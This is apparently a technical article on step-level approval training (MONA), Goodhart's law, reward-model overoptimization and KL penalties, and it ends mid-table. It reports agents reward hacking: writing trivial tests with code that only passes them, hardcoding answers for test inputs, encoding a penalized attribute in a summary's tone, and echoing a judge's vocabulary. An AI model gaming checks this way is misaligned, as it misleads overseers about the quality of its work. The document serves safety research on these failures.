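# Limiting optimization pressure on learned approval models at each step

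## What step-level approval is and how it can be gamed

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the result and running another command. In step-level approval, an overseer, either a person or a trusted AI system, judges each action by itself, and training rewards the agent for the actions the overseer approves of. Training involves too many actions to judge by hand, so developers train a second model to predict the overseer's judgment and use its predictions as the reward. This second model makes mistakes, and strong training towards high scores moves the agent towards exploiting them, which in some cases takes only one action.

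A *step* is one action by the agent, such as a message, a tool call or a block of code, that is scored before the agent acts again. A learned *approval model* assigns this score, called the *approval score*. The score is a proxy for the action's *real quality*, which is how good the action is by the standard the overseer cares about. An *exploit* is an action with a high approval score and low real quality. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, and the *reference policy* is the trusted one from which the agent starts, for instance the language model before any training on approval. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection shifts the agent's choices away from the reference policy and towards high approval scores.

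Models that score steps, called process reward models, are already common in agent training. Developers first built them to check chains of reasoning. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) lists later ones for agents, including Web-Shepherd, which learned from annotated records of web browsing, and AgentPRM, which scores a step by its promise and progress. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge model sorts each step of a computer-using agent into one of nine classes, and each class has a score that enters the agent's reward. Some process reward models learn from how tasks turned out after a step rather than from anyone's opinion of the step, and this difference matters for safety.

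### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned step-level approval into a precise training method. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method formalizes an idea close to the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. It is easiest to see against ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward. There, in state $s_i$, training favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

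$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

the reward now plus the expected sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor γ that can make distant rewards count for less. Because of the sum, an agent can learn to do something useless today that pays off ten steps later. Sometimes this is good planning. Sometimes the early action prepares the ground for a trick that no overseer would have spotted.

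Myopic optimization drops the sum, so that training judges each action only on its own step's reward. An agent that learned this way and had nothing else to go on would be short-sighted, and Farquhar and colleagues put the foresight back by another route. Their agent maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the approval: the overseer's estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice they cut each recorded run into episodes of one step, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply a standard training update. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step of the plan looks worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

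Step-level approval only works if the overseer judges each action by forecasting its results. If the overseer waits to see what an action leads to and then approves of good results, the approval reintroduces the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that first summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan from its summary alone. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and penalized summaries that mentioned it. When the approval for a summary came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It did not learn to do this when a language model rated the summary directly.

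The method's benefit can be stated as a theorem about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw the training problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose utility nodes represent what training maximizes. An agent has a *control incentive* on a node exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision through that node to a utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility, and the present action affects each one through the states in between, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only utilities for the action at step $i$ are the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the current approval $r^A_i$, and no path reaches either one through a later state. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the immediate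 reward and the current approval.

The theorem describes what training rewards but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. An agent might stumble on a strategy that looks good at every step and still ends badly, or it might keep habits from earlier training that the approval never affected. Training also still favors actions that look good to the rater, whether or not they are good, because a rater who wrongly expects an action to turn out well gives just as much reward as one who is right.

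### Hacks over several steps and hacks within one

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not have wanted had they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action receives a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps were jointly necessary for that total, though neither was enough alone. MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking.

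Their coding environment contains an example of each. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, receives a programming problem in plain language and takes two steps: it writes ten test cases, then it writes code. A fixed language model scores the tests between 0 and 1 for validity and correctness, and ignores how much of the problem they cover. The code earns the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, less 0.002 for every character of code. (The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.)

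With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned within about 500 training steps to write one trivial test ten times, followed by code that passed it but did not solve the problem. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its function returned the input unchanged. This strategy needs both steps, because the weak test earns little reward by itself and the code would fail a decent test. The MONA agent received the same rewards, except that the reward for the code was never used to train the writing of the tests. For the same problem, it called Python's sorting function. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

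The single-step hack in this environment needs no preparation. On its second step, the agent can write code that checks which of the listed inputs it has received and returns the expected output for each, without solving the problem. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the agent did this in some cases, with one long if-else statement that covered the tests one by one. The length penalty, rather than anything in MONA, kept this from being the best strategy under the final reward. Such functions are long, and at 0.002 per character, the penalty for 500 characters cancels the reward for passing every test.

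The reward for the code in this experiment came from running tests. Other work has found the same behavior in larger coding projects, and similar behavior against learned judges. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, catalogs code that branches on the sample inputs, file paths and expected strings of the visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between how often agents' programs passed visible tests and how often they passed hidden ones widened as tasks grew more complex, and was larger for weaker models. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, agents hacked far more often when the problem was ambiguous. The rate of hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though *EvilGenie* could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. All three studies look at finished work, so they are better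 evidence that agents exploit flawed scores than that agents do so within a single step.

When a language model is the judge, output can win approval by looking better without being better. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward depends on whether a judge model decides that the agent has repeatedly tried to fix and retest its code. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times, so the researchers added automatic checks that penalize empty repetition and can never add reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted the judge's favored vocabulary. The judge's acceptance rate for the system's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

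Farquhar, Lindner and Shah still consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain. A single action offers fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation than a long plan does, it cannot first steer the world into a situation no overseer has seen, and the designer can choose a step size small enough to limit the damage. They expect single-step hacking to produce useless behavior more often than dangerous behavior. A reader of the post asked whether training would simply teach the agent to fool its judges. Shah answered that a careless overseer might approve a click on the wrong link of a restaurant's website but would then approve going back, so the agent would waste some time and still book the table.

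That is plausible for careless errors by an overseer facing a fairly weak agent, which is the case Shah was responding to. It is less reassuring for a learned approval model, which tends to repeat an error whenever a similar action comes up. Training then raises the probability of any action that benefits from the error. The designers' other protection, keeping steps small, only works if the overseer can evaluate those steps accurately. Farquhar and colleagues call their case for preferring single-step hacks pragmatic, and they recommend pairing MONA with another defense against such hacks.

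### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

An approval model can be accurate on almost everything the agent does and still be badly wrong about the action it scores highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most here.

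The milder one is *regressional* Goodhart, which requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus an error. For step-level approval, $M$ is the approval score and $G$ is the action's real quality. An action can get a very high score through high quality, a large error in its favor, or both, so choosing the highest-scoring actions selects for error as well as quality.

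The size of the effect is known for simple cases. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers K candidate changes to a system, with normally distributed effects and measurement errors. Let σ be the spread of the measured scores and h² the share of their variance that reflects true differences. The best-scoring candidate leads the average by σκ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and a share 1 − h² of that lead is error. If h² is one half, the error averages about 0.77σ with 10 candidates and 1.25σ with 100. Searching more candidates increases the overstatement in absolute terms, but it also increases the winner's true quality, so the winner falls short of its score without the search doing harm.

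Harm depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, and further selection makes things worse. They call this strong Goodhart, and use weak Goodhart for cases where further selection is merely useless. As a rough guide for the thick-tailed case, they calculate that even with an overall correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, they construct a case in which selection drives the expected goal down without limit because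 the worst options have the largest errors, as exploits do.

The more dangerous mechanism is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves the choice outside the range of cases where the score and the quality went together. An approval model learns from an overseer's judgments of mostly ordinary actions. It has few or no examples of strange actions, so its scores for them are extrapolations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that extrapolation can fail badly even with clean data. In its example, a straight line fitted to data from a randomized experiment predicts that data with arbitrarily small error, but the treatment it ranks best falls far short of its prediction because it lies where the data are sparse. Step scorers have a related weakness. According to research cited in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained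 process reward models do worse than suitably prompted general language models on material that differs from the reward models' training data.

Ordinary validation is poorly suited to catching the problem because it measures average accuracy on typical actions. Wahi points out that a kind of mistake can be so rare that it barely affects the validation figures, yet still account for most of what the agent does after optimization. Weak optimization may also never reach the actions that the approval model misjudges, so good results at low pressure are little evidence of what will happen at high pressure.

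Two further mechanisms play a smaller part. In *causal* Goodhart, the score depends on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how quality rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows, gives the example of a reward model that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the score. The models in those experiments were too weak to do this, and the researchers warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for models that could.

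### A worked example

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. Its numbers are invented. At one step of a task, the reference policy chooses among three actions:

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Approval score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −10 |

In a coding task, the ordinary action might be a harmless edit that fixes nothing, the good action might be a working repair, and the exploit might be a patch that looks like an excellent repair but corrupts users' data. The approval model scores only the exploit incorrectly, and the exploit makes up 1 in every 1,000 actions that the reference policy takes. A developer who checked 1,000 of those actions at random would have a 37% chance of never seeing it.

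The reference policy's average quality is 0.099 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.089. An agent that always took the good action would score 1, so there is good reason to push the agent towards higher approval. But a pure maximizer takes the exploit every time. Its approval score is 3 and its real quality is −10, far worse than with no optimization.

If the agent takes the good action with probability g and the exploit with probability x, its average quality is g − 10x, which is positive as long as x is less than a tenth of g. Under the reference policy, x is about a hundredth of g, so there is some room to optimize before average quality turns negative. But the exploit has the higher score, so methods that favor actions in proportion to their scores raise x by a larger factor than g.

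The example assumes that the exploit is initially rare. Wahi works through a similar invented case with five possible outputs and two flawed scores. One score overrates rare, poor outputs, and optimizing towards it improves real quality under moderate pressure but ruins it under heavy pressure. The other overrates the most common output, which is also the worst, so optimizing towards it lowers quality from the start. In that case, no limit on pressure can do better than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

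Where exploits are rare, developers can limit the search within each step in four main ways, with or without MONA. A penalty on KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the agent's action probabilities and the reference policy's, reduces the agent's reward as it moves away from the reference policy. Quantilization picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's actions, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest approval score. A small sample will seldom include a rare exploit. Early stopping ends training while the approval score could still rise, ideally before real quality starts to fall. Farquhar and colleagues mention all of these methods except best-of-n sampling, and doubt that anyone can tune them reliably when the overseer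 cannot recognize a hack.

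## How real quality changes as pressure on the approval score rises

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how hard the agent searches for approval, and choosing it well requires knowing how real quality changes with that pressure. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer one prompt at a time. In many of those experiments, real quality rises with pressure, peaks and then falls while the approval score keeps climbing. In others, quality did not fall within the range tested, and in a few cases it fell from the start.

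### Measuring the pressure

The most common measure is KL divergence. If the reference policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the agent takes it with probability $\pi(a)$, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree. In the worked example above, the reference policy takes the ordinary action, the good action and the exploit with probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. Suppose training changes these to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Then

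$$D=0.50\log\tfrac{0.50}{0.900}+0.49\log\tfrac{0.49}{0.099}+0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.001}\approx-0.29+0.78+0.02=0.51.$$

A second measure is the largest density ratio, the highest value of $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ over all actions. A third is the gain in average approval score. The table lists all three measures for this agent (labeled "cautious") and for two others.

| Agent | Probabilities (ordinary, good, exploit) | KL divergence | Largest density ratio | Gain in approval score | Real quality |
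|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Exploiting | 0.784, 0.086, 0.130 | 0.51 | 130 | 0.37 | −1.21 |
| Ideal | 0, 1, 0 | 2.31 | 10.1 | 0.90 | 1 |

The cautious and exploiting agents have the same KL divergence and similar approval gains, but the cautious agent is useful and the exploiting agent does serious damage. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare action becomes much more likely. The density ratio does reflect that increase, but it is almost the same for the cautious agent and the ideal one. It is also hard to measure for a language model, because it is a maximum over everything the model could write, and one harmless phrase can determine it. The approval gain counts the approval model's errors as improvement, and its scale differs between approval models.

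In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples n is itself a measure of optimization pressure. It is easy to control, but its effect depends on how varied the reference policy's actions are. If a hundred drafts are nearly identical, selecting the one with the highest approval score makes little difference. Reinforcement learning also has no counterpart to n.

KL divergence also doesn't account for where the approval model is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a KL penalty with a method that models the region where the reward model's predictions are valid. The penalty failed at fairly small KL divergences, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger ones.

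### The original experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first extensive measurements of these curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality at every level of pressure would have taken many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. (A reward model scores a whole response, much as an approval model scores a step.) This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always labeled as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

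The language models were versions of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions, and most had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers applied pressure by best-of-n sampling or by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They shifted the scores to give the starting policy an average of zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 0.5 is a gain of half a standard deviation.

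With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted new scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory at the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The researchers found no good formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

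Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Take best-of-n with the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or about 150 samples:

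| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples n (approximate) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Six samples already give three quarters of the largest possible gain. For any α and β, a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak gives three quarters of the gain, or about 85% with reinforcement learning. A developer who doesn't know where the peak lies therefore loses fairly little by stopping well short of it.

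The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top-scoring answer was about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

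### Size, labels and method

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across sizes while β fell, so real quality peaked later and higher with a larger proxy.

More labels also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold score as training on them once, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially.

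Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and it also reached overoptimization at a higher divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports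 a much higher KL divergence for PPO than for best-of-n.

A limit of 10 nats therefore means something different for each method. KL divergence can rank runs of the same method by pressure, but it cannot show which method applies more. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL divergence without adding pressure, and that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

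### Why the curves bend

Gao and colleagues explain the curves with two of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Under regressional Goodhart, only part of any increase in the proxy score is real, and that part is a fixed share when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this mechanism can explain why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. On this view, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust. This account is an interpretation of the fitted numbers, since no experiment separated the two mechanisms.

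Noise by itself can also bend the curve if it is not normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when this happens for best-of-n. Let $Q(u)$ be the average real quality of the reference policy's responses at quantile $u$ of the score, so that $u=0.99$ marks the start of the top 1%. The expected quality of the chosen response is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

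As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards $u=1$. With 64 samples, almost half of the choices come from the top 1% of the reference policy's responses. More samples can lower quality only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring responses are worse than lower-scoring ones.

If real quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, the effect of more pressure depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving. With Laplace errors, whose tails are thicker, it levels off. With still heavier tails, it rises and then falls back to the reference policy's average. Quality can end up below that average only if errors depend on it. Gui and colleagues showed that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if the errors vary most among the worst responses, as they do with exploits.

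*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The curve can change direction as many times as $Q$ does, so the list is complete only if $Q$ changes direction at most once. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a curve that is still rising at n = 100 does not show that 10,000 samples would be safe.

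### Direct preference methods and newer models

Direct preference optimization and related methods do not use a separate reward model. They train the policy directly to favor the preferred response in each pair of a dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied three such methods to models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They used seven strengths of regularization and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

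Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose limits on divergence, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in D, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are good evidence that quality rises and then falls but weak evidence for one exact formula.

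Smaller models overoptimized more, which is unexpected given the 2022 result on policy size. This is probably because the policy in these methods also serves as an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to best-of-n with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also derived a limit on the gain. Assume that gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ, that there are $M$ comparisons, and that a fraction $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. A policy with KL divergence of at most $D$ can then gain no more than

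$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $D$ applies even to a perfect proxy and explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to d. The part with $M$ limits how much pressure the labels can support, and doubling the number of labels justifies at most about 0.7 nats more. If every response is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the labels by only 37%.

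A fit to the square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the measured peaks with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones, although plain log M did about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and their law describes the height of the peak rather than the fall after it.

In Gui and colleagues' tests on existing reward models, overoptimization was uncommon. They examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using best-of-n with up to 32 responses per prompt. In six pairings, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average. Only one met their strict test for a rise and fall, with accuracy that peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as n exceeded one, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32.

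Training against a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing, used them to train policies, and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating. Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

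With the reasoning judges, larger policies also peaked sooner, near training step 130 for the policy with 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for the one with 4 billion. This does not contradict the 2022 finding that policy size barely affects where the peak occurs, because that finding was about the KL divergence at the peak, not the training step, and Raychev and colleagues have no reliable KL measurements.

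Their study also illustrates the weakness of using a learned gold model, whose scores can overstate real quality if it shares the proxy's weaknesses. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the best-rated stage of training began with the same line. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of outputs from the two kinds of training, it preferred the output from training with the quick judges in 42 pairs, a margin too small to show which kind was better.

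### From a single response to a single step

A response to a single prompt has the same structure as an approved step. In both, the model faces a situation, chooses an action and receives a score for that action alone. MONA divides a long task into one-step episodes, so the approval model's errors should affect each step much as they would affect a single response.

In experiments on whole responses, the prompts come from a fixed collection. An agent's earlier actions, however, determine which states it reaches later, and some of those may be unlike anything in the approval model's training data. The room for optimization also depends on the type of action. If the reference policy chooses evenly among ten buttons, no agent can diverge from it by more than log 10, or 2.3 nats, at that step, whereas a block of code leaves as much room for search as a written answer. The peaks in real quality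 measured for whole responses, in nats or samples, therefore don't carry over directly to individual steps.

Another difference is that a gold model scores the text it is given, whereas approval of a step is a forecast of how that step will turn out, which can be wrong even if the approval model imitates the overseer perfectly. Errors can also do more harm. A bad answer to a riddle lowers an average slightly, but an agent that deletes the wrong files may do damage that later steps can't repair.

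Choosing among robot actions is closer to the step-level case. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot draw up to 75 short movement sequences at each decision. A verifier scored the sequences for safety and progress, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one for five control steps before choosing again. The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a learned model.

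Across 60 tasks, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of safely completed runs from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But in one group of tasks, which the researchers chose because it showed the problem clearly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. They also tested a rule that allowed only actions the verifier predicted to be safe. When the verifier misjudged the positions of objects, the number of unsafe actions that passed this rule and were selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

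## Penalizing divergence from a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a KL penalty, which subtracts a coefficient β from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. The lower β is, the further the agent can move from the reference policy to gain approval. The penalty is easy to add to training and protects well against actions that the approval model slightly overrates. It protects poorly against rare actions with very inflated scores, because making them somewhat more likely adds little to the KL divergence.

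### The objective and its optimum

At a given step, let $A(a)$ be the approval score of action $a$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)A(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

the expected approval minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$. To find the best policy, write $A(a)$ as $\beta\log e^{A(a)/\beta}$ and merge the two sums:

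$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $\pi_0(a)e^{A(a)/\beta}$ add up to some total $Z$. Dividing them by $Z$ gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(approval/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. An action that the reference policy never takes still has probability zero, however high its approval, and doubling every action's approval has the same effect as halving β.

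Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(approval/β) is the strength of the evidence for each action, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Maximizing $J$ means fitting the agent to that posterior as closely as possible. This explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring action, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

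The Bayesian reading also distinguishes a wrong target $\pi^*$ from training that fails to reach the target. Exploits make the target wrong, so better training only brings the agent closer to a bad policy. With β = 0.5, a score of 3 counts as evidence of about 400 to 1 in favor of an action over one that scores 0, even if the approval model was never trained on anything similar. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account so far gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

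### What the penalty does to a rare exploit

In the worked example from the first section, the ordinary action, the good action and the exploit have approval scores of 0, 1 and 3 and real qualities of 0, 1 and −10. Applying the formula at several values of β gives these policies:

| β | Probabilities (ordinary, good, exploit) | Average approval score | KL divergence | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
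| No optimization | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.843, 0.153, 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.757, 0.226, 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.442, 0.359, 0.198 | 0.95 | 1.20 | −1.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.005, 0.032, 0.963 | 2.92 | 6.55 | −9.60 |

Real quality peaks at 0.11, near β = 1.9. An agent that always took the good action would score 1, so even the best choice of β achieves only about 2% of the possible improvement. As β falls, the odds of the exploit against the good action grow in proportion to exp(2/β). Average quality turns negative once those odds exceed one in ten, which happens at β ≈ 0.87, where the divergence is only 0.16 nats. At β = 0.5 the agent takes the exploit a fifth of the time, and the divergence is only 1.2 nats.

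The previous section described a "cautious" agent with a divergence of 0.51 nats and a real quality of 0.39. At that divergence, the penalty leads instead to the policy with the highest approval, which takes the exploit about 8% of the time and has a real quality of −0.50.

The cost of making a rare action common does not depend on its score. The cheapest way to raise an action's probability from $p$ to $x$ is to scale down all the others equally, which costs

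$$x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

If the reference policy takes an action with probability $p=0.001$, a divergence of 1.2 nats is enough for the agent to take it with probability $x\approx0.26$, and 6.9 nats is enough for the agent to take it every time. At 10 nats, about the highest divergence in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, a policy could always take an action that the reference policy takes once in 22,000 times.

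### Computing the penalty in training

Most agents write their actions as a series of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A block of code may contain hundreds of them, and nobody can sum over every possible block. Training instead estimates the divergence from the actions the agent actually samples. The probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

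$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid a_{<t})}.$$

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses a setup that applies the penalty at every token but gives the learned score only at the last one. In step-level approval, the last token is the end of the step, and the sum of per-token log-ratios should stop there too. Including later steps would reward the agent for steering towards states where it expects to diverge less, which is the kind of incentive that MONA's one-step episodes remove.

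Three estimators are in common use, all from a note by John Schulman. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) lists them together. Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the agent. The last column gives the average gradient of each estimator, which Tang and Munos (2025) derive in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

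| Estimator | Formula | Value if the agent doubled the token's probability | Value if the agent halved it | Effect of differentiating it |
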